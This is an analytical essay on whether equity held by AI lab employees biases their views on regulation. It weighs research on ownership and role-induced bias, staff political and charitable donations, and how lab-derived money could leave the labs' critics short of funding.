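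The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later. If lab equity has a similar effect, an employee who gives all her shares away loses her financial interest but may keep the outlook she formed while she held them. The favourable argument's third premise could then be true without making her impartial. A changed outlook isn't necessarily biased, though. The Israeli voters may have learned something true about the cost of conflict.

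In an experiment for *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, Margalit and Shayo (2017) gave 1,560 adults in England £50 each to invest in real companies over six weeks in 2016. Another 311 traded the same kind of shares with pretend money, 312 invested real money in assets that tracked the ratings of American baseball teams, and 520 didn't trade at all. The people with real shares moved to the right on inequality, fairness and luck, by 11 to 14% of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. Their support for letting people invest national insurance contributions in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points.

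The baseball and pretend-money groups moved less, and their shifts could have been chance. This is only weak evidence that real ownership caused the larger shift, because the difference between the real-money and pretend-money estimates was smaller than the standard error of the pretend-money estimate alone. According to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, a summary of the published study, real shareholders also moved to the right on market regulation and tax. The change in values largely persisted a year later.

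*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* found a similar shift outside an experiment. It examined customer-owned companies that became listed firms, which made share ownership more prominent in the affected areas. The vote share of right-of-centre parties there rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Conversions that did not lead to a public listing helped the researchers rule out wealth and tax as the main explanations. Because the results describe areas, they can't show how much any one shareholder changed.

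### Shares in companies that regulation would hurt

Asking an investor in oil companies about climate policy is roughly like asking a lab employee about binding limits on their lab. In *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,806 American adults and assigned 2,406 of them to trade energy shares for six weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Half of these investors started with shares in renewable energy companies and half with shares in fossil-fuel companies such as ExxonMobil. Most had real portfolios worth $50 or $100, and about a fifth traded with pretend money.

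Fossil-fuel investors with real shares became slightly more supportive of climate action, by 0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.089 for the renewable investors. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so both shifts are very small.) If the fossil-fuel investors had bent their beliefs to suit their holdings, they should have become less supportive. Owning energy shares of either kind raised support by about 0.073, and views shifted by about 0.016 toward the owner's own holdings. This second effect may be due to chance.

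The comparison is weak because all the investors could trade both kinds of share after three weeks, so many fossil-fuel investors ended up owning some renewable companies. At three weeks, when holdings were still separate, support had risen by 0.059 among renewable investors and by 0.033 among fossil-fuel investors, though the increase among fossil-fuel investors was too small to distinguish from zero. Eight months after the trading, the overall effect had roughly halved.

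Hanlon and colleagues attribute the shared increase to learning, because the investors read more financial news and knew more about companies' emissions. A lab employee has much less to learn from owning shares, since she already works on the technology. The investors' tilt toward their own holdings is more relevant to her case, but it was tiny when the stake was $100.

Bernard, Cade and Hodge (2018), in *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership*, tested whether shareholders oppose a law that would hurt their company. They gave each of 280 graduate business students $20 of stock in one of four companies, chosen at random, including Starbucks. Months later, they asked how likely the students were to vote for a statewide minimum wage of $15 an hour, which would probably have reduced Starbucks' profits. On average, the Starbucks shareholders were no more opposed to it than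 the other students.

The owners did expect to feel more discomfort when voting for a measure that would harm Starbucks. Ownership also seemed to matter more among US nationals, who are more likely to vote on such measures. But Bernard and colleagues tested six personal characteristics against three outcomes, and one or two of those 18 tests would probably show an effect this strong by chance. The average result deserves more weight, partly because the researchers registered their methods in advance and the journal accepted their proposal before they knew the outcome.

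### Taking a side

Lawsuits, like shares, give people an interest in a question, and they make bias easier to recognise because both sides can study the same evidence. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students and randomly assigned them to be plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 claim over a road accident. Everyone read the same 27 pages about the case. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a judge had awarded the plaintiff, and the researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

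In the 26 pairs that received no special instructions, the plaintiff's guess of the judge's award was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. The judge had awarded $30,560. Learning can't explain this gap, because both sides had the same information and random assignment had made them alike at the start. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people weighing information selectively.

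In earlier experiments with the same case, warning people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In the 23 pairs that did so, the gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. With so few pairs, the true gap could still be sizeable.

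A staff donor who reminds herself that equity might bias her is relying on the remedy that failed. Before rejecting a grant to a campaign against her lab, she could write down the best reasons to think the campaign would work, which is closer to the remedy that succeeded. The students were playing for course grades in a half-hour dispute, whereas lab employees can argue about AI policy with well-informed colleagues for years. That experience may not protect them, since Babcock and colleagues cite signs of the same bias among trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts.

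The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Standard measures of study quality did not explain these differences.

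Biased judgement is only one possible reason. Manufacturers may also sponsor trials of their most promising products, compare them with weak alternatives or leave bad results unpublished. The review is about researchers who receive a company's money, so it applies more directly to safety groups that lab donors might fund than to the donors themselves.

### Colleagues and the role a job gives

Some lab staff believe that friends, colleagues and a prestigious job influence them much more than their shares do. Nobody seems to have compared these influences at an AI lab, but experiments elsewhere make the claim plausible.

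*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and others on behalf of the student. The researchers told all of them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they had been given. Spamann (2024) prefers "role-induced bias" to terms such as "self-serving bias" because the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. He attributes it to a general habit of interpreting evidence so that it all fits one conclusion.

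A job at a frontier lab also gives people a side. If the role alone changes how an employee reads evidence, paying her in cash instead of equity would remove her stake in the company but not this bias. However, lab employees choose their side, so they may already hold the views that go with it when they join.

Daily contact can change attitudes too. In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (2021), Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth studied recruits to the Norwegian military, which had assigned women at random to some squads and not others. After eight weeks of living and working with women, men were 14 percentage points more likely to think mixed teams performed at least as well as single-sex ones, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

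That shift is two or three times as large as the one among Israeli shareholders, which fits what lab staff say about themselves. But the recruits shared rooms and worked together all day, while the shareholders had $50 or $100 invested and answered a short weekly survey. The two studies also asked about different things. A fair comparison would need people with the same job but different amounts of equity, and people with the same equity but different colleagues.

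The Starbucks experiment also included a small test of whether shareholders influenced their friends. Students who spent more time with shareholders were no more likely to buy Starbucks products or to oppose the minimum wage. But with only $20 at stake, the shareholders had little reason to talk about their shares. They mentioned Starbucks no more often than other students did, whereas colleagues at a lab talk about AI all the time.

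If contact with colleagues is the main influence, former employees might gradually return to the views they held before joining, as the Norwegian recruits did. The effects of ownership in Israel and England lasted longer.

### Why a comparison of employers is not enough

Most research on jobs and political views compares people in different occupations, so any difference could arise because the work changed people's views or because people with different views chose different work. The little evidence about AI researchers has the same problem. Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried, working there may make people worried, or those who worry less may leave.

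Different histories can produce the same mix of views among a lab's staff at a given time. To use invented figures, suppose half of all qualified candidates are confident that lab work is a good response to AI risk, compared with 80% of a lab's staff.

| Share confident in lab work | Selection only | Influence only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hires on their first day | 80% | 50% | 65% |
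| The same hires two years later, including leavers | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Those still at the lab after two years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A survey of current staff measures only the last row. In the mixture, five of every 100 hires change their views because of the job, and the departure of about 12 sceptics accounts for the rest of the difference.

The distinction between selection and influence matters for predicting what donors will do. If selection explains the gap, staff had these views before they owned any shares, and selling the shares will not change them. If influence explains it, timing matters more, because a donor might judge a campaign for binding limits differently before joining a lab, after five years there, and some time after leaving.

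To separate the two, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they join, and keep surveying those who quit. They would also need a comparison group, because everyone's views change as AI advances. People who received an offer and turned it down would be a natural choice. The effect of joining would then be

(joiners' later views − their earlier views) − (decliners' later views − their earlier views)

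Suppose confidence among joiners rises from 65% to 70% over two years, while among decliners it falls from 40% to 35%. The estimated effect of joining is then 10 percentage points, twice the joiners' own 5-point rise.

The estimate would still be imperfect. Someone who turns down an offer may join a safety nonprofit, whose staff have their own shared outlook, so part of the 10 points could come from that workplace. People who decline may also have been about to change their minds anyway, for the same reasons they declined. It would be better to compare applicants who narrowly passed the final interview with those who narrowly failed, but no lab is likely to reject enough of them for a precise answer, and rejection could itself worsen people's views of the company.

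A simpler survey could test for loyalty to an employer without following anyone over time. Researchers could ask half the staff at each lab about a law that would burden only Anthropic, and the other half about an otherwise identical law that would burden only OpenAI. Staff who dislike regulation in general would oppose either law. If staff at each lab were harsher on the law that would burden their own company, that would show a partiality general worry about AI can't explain. This partiality could still come from admiration they had for the company before they joined.

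Separating the effect of equity from that of the workplace requires a case where one changes and the other doesn't. Anthropic's share price fell steeply soon after its listing, while its employees kept the same colleagues. Surveys before and after the fall could have shown whether employees' views of regulation changed with the share price, although news that moves the price can also change people's minds directly. There will be another chance in spring 2027, when most staff become free to sell. But staff will choose whether to sell, and those who do may already have lost some confidence in the company.

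### From $100 to a lab fortune

The ownership experiments used sums too small to make much difference to participants' lives. In the American study, $100 was about 5% of the median participant's liquid assets. An early Anthropic employee may hold $8 million in shares, which could be most of her wealth and 20 times her yearly salary.

We can't tell from the experiments how the effect grows over that range. In the Israeli study, people who received $100 moved 0.016 further than people who received $50, on a scale from 0 for right-wing parties to 1 for left-wing ones. Going from $100 to $8 million takes about 16 doublings. If each doubling added 0.016, the extra shift would be about a quarter of the whole scale. But the standard error was 0.018, so the true effect of doubling the stake could be zero, or large enough that 16 doublings would move someone across most of the scale.

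Jha and Shayo did not find a direct incentive, but they thought a larger holding would probably create one. That seems reasonable, since someone with $50 in shares gains almost nothing by deceiving herself about a law, while someone with $8 million may gain a great deal. The small effects in these experiments are therefore poor evidence that lab equity has a small effect.

None of these studies tested people who had pledged their shares to charity. The Israeli voters who were cashed out early come closest, but they received the money themselves. A pledge might reduce bias by shrinking the donor's private stake, but it might make any remaining bias harder for her to notice, since she can tell herself that a higher share price helps the people her donations will reach.

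Anthropic's rules for matching equity donations offer a possible test of whether financial stakes change judgement. The match is far more generous for staff who joined by the end of 2024 than for those who joined just afterwards. People hired within a few weeks of the cut-off probably had similar views, salaries and colleagues, but the earlier group has more reason to pledge equity to charity. If the two groups now judge binding limits differently, the difference in matching terms would be a likely cause. Few people joined that close to the cut-off, though, so the comparison could detect only a large difference.

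## What lab staff have given so far

The fourth premise of the favourable argument is that lab donors give according to their concern about AI risk. Anthropic's staff have had little chance to show whether they do, because most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027. They have made some political gifts, which campaigns have to report, and some charitable gifts, which mostly stay private.

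Any of these gifts could come from concern about AI, an interest in the employer's success or a general wish to do good. The choice of recipient often helps distinguish these motives. When an Anthropic employee supports a candidate whom Anthropic's allies also support, concern about AI and company interest explain the gift equally well, but company interest is a poor explanation for funding a campaign to restrict her own lab.

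### Political gifts by Anthropic's staff

In March 2026 Transformer counted $401,250 in gifts from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four candidates for Congress. One was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and the main author of his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Another was Scott Wiener, a California state senator who led the effort to pass a similar law, SB 53. The other two were Valerie Foushee, a congresswoman from North Carolina, and Manny Rutinel, a state representative in Colorado.

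By the eve of the November elections, Anthropic's staff had given the four campaigns about $675,000, according to Transformer's tracker of reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Counting gifts to other candidates and political committees with an interest in AI, they had given $5.29 million. The table compares their gifts with those of Google staff, who include employees of Google DeepMind.

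| Recipient | Anthropic staff | Google staff |
|---|---|---|
| Public First and two allied super PACs | $3.36 million | None listed |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $790,000 | None listed |
| AnthroPAC, Anthropic's own committee | $360,000 | None listed |
| Alex Bores | $263,000 | $74,000 |
| Scott Wiener | $202,000 | $80,000 |
| Manny Rutinel | $192,000 | $42,000 |
| Valerie Foushee | $17,500 | None listed |
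| Other candidates | $106,000 | $79,000 |
| Total | $5.29 million | $274,000 |

Seven people gave nearly four fifths of the Anthropic total, and they gave it to super PACs, which cannot legally coordinate their spending with candidates. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a donation Baeza Garcia reported in July, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave the same group $999,900. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI over safety, gave $600,000 to Public First and its two allies, one supporting Democrats and the other Republicans. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave all of the $790,000 listed for Dream NYC.

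A gift of this size is good evidence that an employee is strongly motivated. Political gifts get no company match or tax deduction. An employee who sold $10 million of shares in early 2026 might have kept $6 million after tax, so a $1 million gift would cost her a sixth of what she kept. The same gift is a much smaller sacrifice for Amodei, who is a billionaire.

It is harder to tell why staff gave. Public First has supported both Bores and Wiener, and it belongs to the same network as Public First Action, to which Anthropic itself has given $40 million. An employee who fears AI would want these candidates to win, but so might one who wants her company's policies to succeed.

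A wider group gave directly to candidates, including at least 55 Anthropic employees, about 1% of the workforce. Some had separately described their fears about AI. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, gave the legal maximum of $7,000 to each of four candidates. Joe Carlsmith gave $7,000 to Rutinel. Drake Thomas, who had wondered whether political gifts might do more good than matched charity, gave $24,500 to four campaigns. For these three, concern about risk is the more natural explanation, though the other explanation could also apply.

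The gifts in Michigan also suggest that donors cared about an issue more than a candidate. Leike and Ziegler each gave $7,000 to both Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, rivals for the Democratic nomination to the US Senate. They may have wanted whoever won to take AI seriously, or supported one candidate first and the other later.

Donations to AnthroPAC fit the company's interest best. Anthropic set up the PAC in April, and employees fund it voluntarily, up to a legal limit of $5,000 each per year. It gives to candidates of both parties, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) notes that large companies often use such committees to support candidates aligned with their business interests. About 50 employees gave the full $5,000. They included sales managers and policy staff, but also Leike, Ziegler and several others who had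 given heavily to Bores. Some safety-motivated staff evidently saw no conflict between supporting their company's political influence and supporting regulation.

Bores received more from Anthropic's staff than any other candidate, but he lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two main AI super PAC networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. That was about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

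### What the filings leave out

An individual can give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. This limit hides how much donors care, because someone willing to give a candidate $500,000 can give no more than someone who wanted to give $7,000. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, the median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 directly to campaigns by the end of March, close to the maximum for one candidate. The three largest donors had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000 by supporting many campaigns.

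Campaigns value these gifts more than their size suggests. A candidate can spend the money on staff, rallies or whatever else seems most useful, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their own accounts full before any outside group spends money to support them.

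Donors report their own employers, and the entries can be wrong or out of date. Transformer found $17,500 in gifts listed under OpenAI from someone who had moved to Anthropic in 2024. The Google list shows one researcher giving Bores $14,000, twice the legal limit, probably because the data include a duplicate or a payment the campaign had to return. Some filings reverse Daniel Ziegler's first and last names, so he appears as two donors. Small gifts are also missing, because the FEC doesn't list donors until their gifts add up to $200.

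Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker matches gifts to companies by employer name and follows a chosen set of committees. It therefore misses gifts from spouses who work elsewhere and from people who have left a lab. Leaving out former employees could make lab donors' politics look less varied than they are.

Federal records also leave out state elections. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports gifts to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while the state's lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules. As with the gifts to Bores, concern about AI safety and company interest could both explain these gifts. They show that some employees were following AI legislation far from Anthropic's California headquarters.

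The largest gap is money that passes through nonprofits. Public First Action, which does not name its donors, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that. The remaining $60 million or so is more than 11 times everything the tracker lists for Anthropic's staff, though the $80 million may include money that Public First Action's allied super PACs did disclose. Lab employees could have given much of the remainder or very little. Some of the other side's funding is hidden too. Leading the Future, the main super PAC network opposing strict AI rules, moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

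### Gifts by staff of OpenAI and Google

Donations by OpenAI's staff are a better test of motive, because the company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding opposition to the candidates many of them supported. An early 2026 version of Transformer's tracker listed 11 people under OpenAI who had given a total of $103,050 to Bores and Wiener. By the end of March, OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts directly to campaigns, worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

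*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, gave in line with their chief executive. Public First Action says it has also received money from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. OpenAI employees who give to the group are adding to a campaign funded by a direct competitor.

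A gift to Bores is weaker evidence of concern about AI when it comes from an Anthropic employee than when it comes from an OpenAI employee. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that before we see any gifts, an employee is equally likely to be moved mainly by concern about AI or mainly by the company's interest. If 6% of the concerned staff and 5% of the company-minded staff at Anthropic give to Bores, a gift raises the odds that the donor is concerned from even to only 6 to 5. If the figures at OpenAI are 6% and 1%, a gift raises the odds to 6 to 1.

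This doesn't prove that the OpenAI donors were acting against their financial interest. Brockman's political goals may not be what's best for the value of OpenAI's shares, and an employee could reasonably think that modest regulation would help the company by reassuring the public. The laws that made Bores and Wiener known to these donors mainly require AI developers to be more transparent, which would cost OpenAI far less than a law that delayed its next model. Because so many of the donors work on safety, their gifts are weak evidence about the rest of OpenAI's staff.

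Google's staff gave 71% of their $274,000 in donations to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. Concern about AI is a good explanation for many of these gifts, since Alphabet has many sources of income besides AI and a researcher there would gain little from helping a group that Anthropic funds. But six senior employees, including the legal chief Kent Walker, gave a total of $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. These gifts look more like the kind that executives at large companies usually make to stay on good terms with lawmakers.

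Google employees also gave more per donation to Bores than to El-Sayed, an average of $2,460 compared with $760, and Bores's donors more often gave the maximum. Many of El-Sayed's donors were probably ordinary supporters of his wider politics.

People with similar fears but no job at a lab gave to the same candidates, including employees of Coefficient Giving and of the research nonprofits Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. One AI safety researcher reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had given $129,000 to Bores, Wiener and related causes, more than he had earned that year. If people without lab shares choose the same candidates, lab shares aren't needed to explain the choice.

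The overlap may also exist because these people read the same forums, where several posts urged readers to support Bores and Wiener. Lab staff may have followed advice from people they trust instead of judging the candidates themselves. They would still be acting on concern about AI, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice was good.

### Brockman's money and his staff's objections

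Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to Leading the Future, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The super PAC campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres. The filings in Transformer's tracker list one gift of $12.5 million from Brockman, which is consistent with the couple splitting a first payment of $25 million equally. That gift is more than twice what all of Anthropic's staff together had given to political groups and candidates.

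Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterm elections. The distinction matters legally, but Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president, so he has an unusually strong interest in its success. His gifts fit the company's interests better than concern about AI risk, though he may also sincerely believe that strict state laws would do harm. Leading the Future says it supports a national standard for AI, while Public First Action accuses it of privately fighting all regulation.

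Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025. He could have had many reasons to support the president's party, but he runs a company with a great deal at stake in federal policy.

OpenAI employees objected to Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) draws on internal Slack messages from the dispute. Its account begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft post about OpenAI's views on AI policy and politics. By the end of September, Brockman had told employees that he had no plans to give the second $25 million (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

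In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) attributes the decision partly to the revolt. If the staff did change their president's mind, they kept more money out of politics than Anthropic's staff had put in. Safety-motivated employees can therefore affect AI politics without giving anything, and a record of gifts won't show this influence.

Concern about AI was probably a reason for the revolt, but employees could have raised the same objections to protect the company's interests. A president who funds an unpopular campaign can damage a company's reputation and make it harder to hire researchers, so an employee with OpenAI shares might have wanted him to stop for that reason alone. The gifts to Bores are clearer evidence of concern about AI, because the donors were helping the side that Brockman opposed.

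Even without the withdrawn second gift, Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October and had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. Curi reports that safety groups and their donors had spent $48 million on the year's races by mid-October. Part of this money came from Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers and unions. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described it in June as a $5 million super PAC, and by October it and its sister nonprofit had raised $11.7 million. Donors told Curi that they were motivated mainly by fear that industry money would silence candidates, and less by commitment to a party or a particular policy.

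### Political gifts by founders and chief executives

Amodei's $1 million supported candidates who want AI regulation, while Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, recently gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Transformer's total for Anthropic excludes Brown's gift because the tracker doesn't count the fund as an AI-related group.

Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier political gifts from Brown. He gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Virginia Democrat in 2021, and the $2,900 maximum in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon Democrat whom wealthy effective altruists supported. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026. By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company had sued, and its leaders were trying to repair relations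 with the White House.

The timing suggests that company interest was a motive. Brown has been Anthropic's link to the Trump administration, and the couple have told people privately that they are allies of the Republican Party and want to build relationships in Washington. A founder whose company needs the government's goodwill has an obvious reason to make a political shift public, though the couple may simply have changed their politics, as many people in technology have.

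Another of Brown's gifts is harder to classify. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he gave $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. In 2025 Blackburn led the successful effort to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. A donor might support her because they want states to regulate AI or because they want a powerful Republican ally.

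The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Sam Altman also gave Blackburn $3,300 in October 2024, gave Senator Ted Cruz the same amount that month, and gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund after the election. Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and October 2026. Musk has so many businesses and political interests that we can infer almost nothing about his views on AI safety from this figure.

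The company-interest explanation can account for Amodei's support of regulation, because Anthropic wants those policies, and for Brown's gifts to Republicans, because Anthropic needs access to them. It may be true, but because it fits gifts to opposing sides, neither gift tests it well.

### The share sale of early 2026

Anthropic's tender offer in February gave staff their first chance to raise large sums for charity. That spring, a researcher who advises donors wrote that employees had sold about $5 billion of shares, at most $10 million each, so at least 500 must have sold. Their donor-advised funds reportedly sold another $250 million. The researcher relied partly on private information, and nobody seems to have published a fuller account.

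According to the same account, staff would have sold more of their charitable shares, but either Anthropic or the funds' provider had capped these sales at $250 million. The low charitable total therefore isn't evidence that staff preferred to keep the money. Their pledges, without the company's match, were worth roughly $5 billion at the valuation used in the sale, so the cap let them turn at most a twentieth of their pledges into cash, and less if some of the shares sold came from the match.

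Even so, $250 million is more than a third of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes in an average year since 2014. It may have paid for a great deal of AI safety work, or it may still be in the funds. The sale shows only that staff wanted some of their pledged money in a form they could give.

Some employees apparently delayed giving and used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more options, as Drake Thomas described. Generous people who were confident in Anthropic's growth could make that choice whatever cause they had in mind.

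The $5.29 million in political gifts equals only about a tenth of a percent of what staff received for their own shares in the sale. The donors were unusually eager to influence AI policy, and most of their colleagues have not yet made any public choice of this kind. These gifts are therefore a poor guide to where tens of billions of charitable dollars will go.

### How staff may divide their charitable money

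The researcher who described the sale also guessed, without survey data from donors, that about 30% of donations by Anthropic's people would go to longtermist causes. These causes aim to protect or improve the very long-term future and include much of the work on AI risk. He warned that he had produced his estimates quickly, that they might be completely wrong, and that someone should investigate properly.

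Even if the 30% estimate is much too high, a rough calculation suggests the sums would still be large. At $95 a share, staff pledges and matches come to $76 billion, and 30% of that is about $23 billion. If the true figure were only 10%, these causes would still get $7.6 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to everything since 2014. The share price and the donors' patience would matter at least as much as the exact percentage.

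If the guess is right, most of the money will go to causes other than AI risk. That would count against a strict version of the fourth premise, in which donors follow their concern about AI above all else. But it wouldn't support the rival view that donors serve their company's interests, because an employee who spends her whole pledge on malaria nets has not tilted AI policy toward her lab. General charity would be the best explanation for her gift. Concern about AI and company interest are competing explanations only for the rest of the money.

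The few known charitable gifts fit this pattern. An adviser who manages a global health fund says that donors inside frontier labs have begun sending him large gifts to place, and he is advising on one allocation of at least $10 million over several years. A podcast also prompted AI workers to give $40 million for farm animal welfare. Neither cause has much to do with AI or would obviously help a lab, so these gifts count as general charity.

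These examples don't show that lab staff care more about global health and animals than about AI. An adviser who runs a health fund will mostly hear from people interested in health, and the podcast's appeal attracted donors to the cause it featured. The term "AI workers" also covers many people outside frontier labs. Donors to AI safety may have more reason to stay anonymous, since recipients sometimes assess the donors' employers.

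Some safety groups turn down donations from lab staff. METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. In practice it has generally been stricter than this, and it has declined gifts to protect its impartiality. A lab employee's offer to fund independent testing could therefore be declined and never appear in a list of grants.

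Founders have made few charitable gifts that outsiders can examine. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Such a gift would be general charity and have little to do with AI risk. Because the programme is named after the president, the gift could also help Anthropic with his administration.

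OpenAI's current and former staff could give in November 2025, when the company reopened its donation window. How much they gave, and to whom, doesn't seem to be public, so some former employees could have used the window to support OpenAI's critics without the public knowing.

### Gifts toward binding limits on the donor's own lab

The clearest evidence for the fourth premise would be a gift to a group seeking binding limits that the donor's employer opposes. Gifts to Public First's network only partly meet that test. They promote a government power to block dangerous models, which would apply to Anthropic's models too, but Anthropic also wants governments to have that power.

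OpenAI employees who supported Bores defied OpenAI's president, but they were not backing anything that would stop the company from building or releasing its models. There appears to be no public record of a current employee at any frontier lab funding a campaign to halt frontier development or to restrict their own lab in particular.

We would expect to know about only a few such gifts even if they were fairly common. Suppose 20 employees had each funded a campaign of this kind through a donor-advised fund, and each gift had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none had become public would be 36%. With 100 employees, it would be less than 1%. On these invented figures, the absence of publicly known gifts makes it unlikely that large numbers of staff are secretly funding such campaigns, but a few dozen could be.

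Even if staff had made no such gifts at all, they might be protecting their shares, or they might think that a halt is impossible and that other work would reduce the risk more. Many also haven't yet been able to give most of what they pledged. An employee with $4 million in pledged shares and $12 million in matching stock may have given $7,000 to Bores so far, and her choice of candidate is weak evidence of whether she would spend any of the $16 million on a campaign that Anthropic opposed.

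## Whether sincere donors can still leave critics of the labs short of money

A group that wants frontier development halted could end up short of money even if no donor meant to protect a lab. Each employee might fund the safety work she honestly thinks best. But people with a similar outlook tend to choose similar projects, and when they control much of a field's money, projects that few of them like can go unfunded.

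An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026 described how sincere donors might still leave the labs' critics short of money. Effective altruists decided that AI was one of the world's most important problems, so some of them took jobs at labs, which made them rich. They now give through funds and advisers from the same movement, which pass part of the money to organisations that assess the labs. The author predicted, as Transformer did, that groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's growth will find it easy to raise money, while groups that want the company to slow down, stop or submit to an outside authority will find it hard. The author thought this could happen without anyone arranging it, and did not accuse the donors of hypocrisy.

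The early steps are well supported. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and people still move between the labs, their funders and the groups that assess them. Carlsmith went from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report at Coefficient Giving on how soon transformative AI might arrive, is now on METR's technical staff, and METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

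Many donors probably fund what they believed in before they were rich. That would clear them of bias, but it wouldn't help critics of the labs. In the earlier invented example, half of the highly worried candidates thought labs make things worse, but only five of the 40 who joined did. If all the candidates had the same amount to give, the sceptics would control half of the worried group's money. If only those who joined become rich, the sceptics control an eighth of it, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

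Mistakes that donors share may also last longer in AI safety than in other causes. A charity that hands out malaria nets can measure how many children still die of malaria, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. Donors have to rely on experts to judge which work is useful, and many of those experts work at labs or at organisations the same donors fund.

### From similar preferences to lost independence

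The essay calls the inference that recipients lose their independence when their donors have similar preferences the weakest step in its argument. Most charities get their money from people who believe in their work, and we don't usually think this corrupts them. The essay answers that a recipient has lost its independence once it can't afford to publish a finding that would hurt its funders, even if it has never had such a finding. A drug company that pays the institute testing its drugs creates this problem even when the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

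The comparison is imperfect because a drug company can stop paying with a single decision, whereas Anthropic's donors are thousands of people who decide separately. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its budget from lab staff, and a harsh report leads a fifth of them to stop giving. It would lose 12%, which it could probably survive. If the same money came through one fund and that fund withdrew, the evaluator would lose 60%. The danger therefore depends on how many people control the money as well as how much of it comes from labs.

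Critics can also run short of money even if every organisation still writes what it believes. If donors prefer the evaluators that get on well with Anthropic, those evaluators can hire more researchers and publish more, and the field as a whole becomes friendlier to the company.

Nonprofits that review Anthropic's safety claims could depend on donations from people with large holdings of its shares, even if the nonprofits own none themselves. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks. According to Transformer, the new version recommends that major developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then remarked that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could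 be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might act as outside reviewers.

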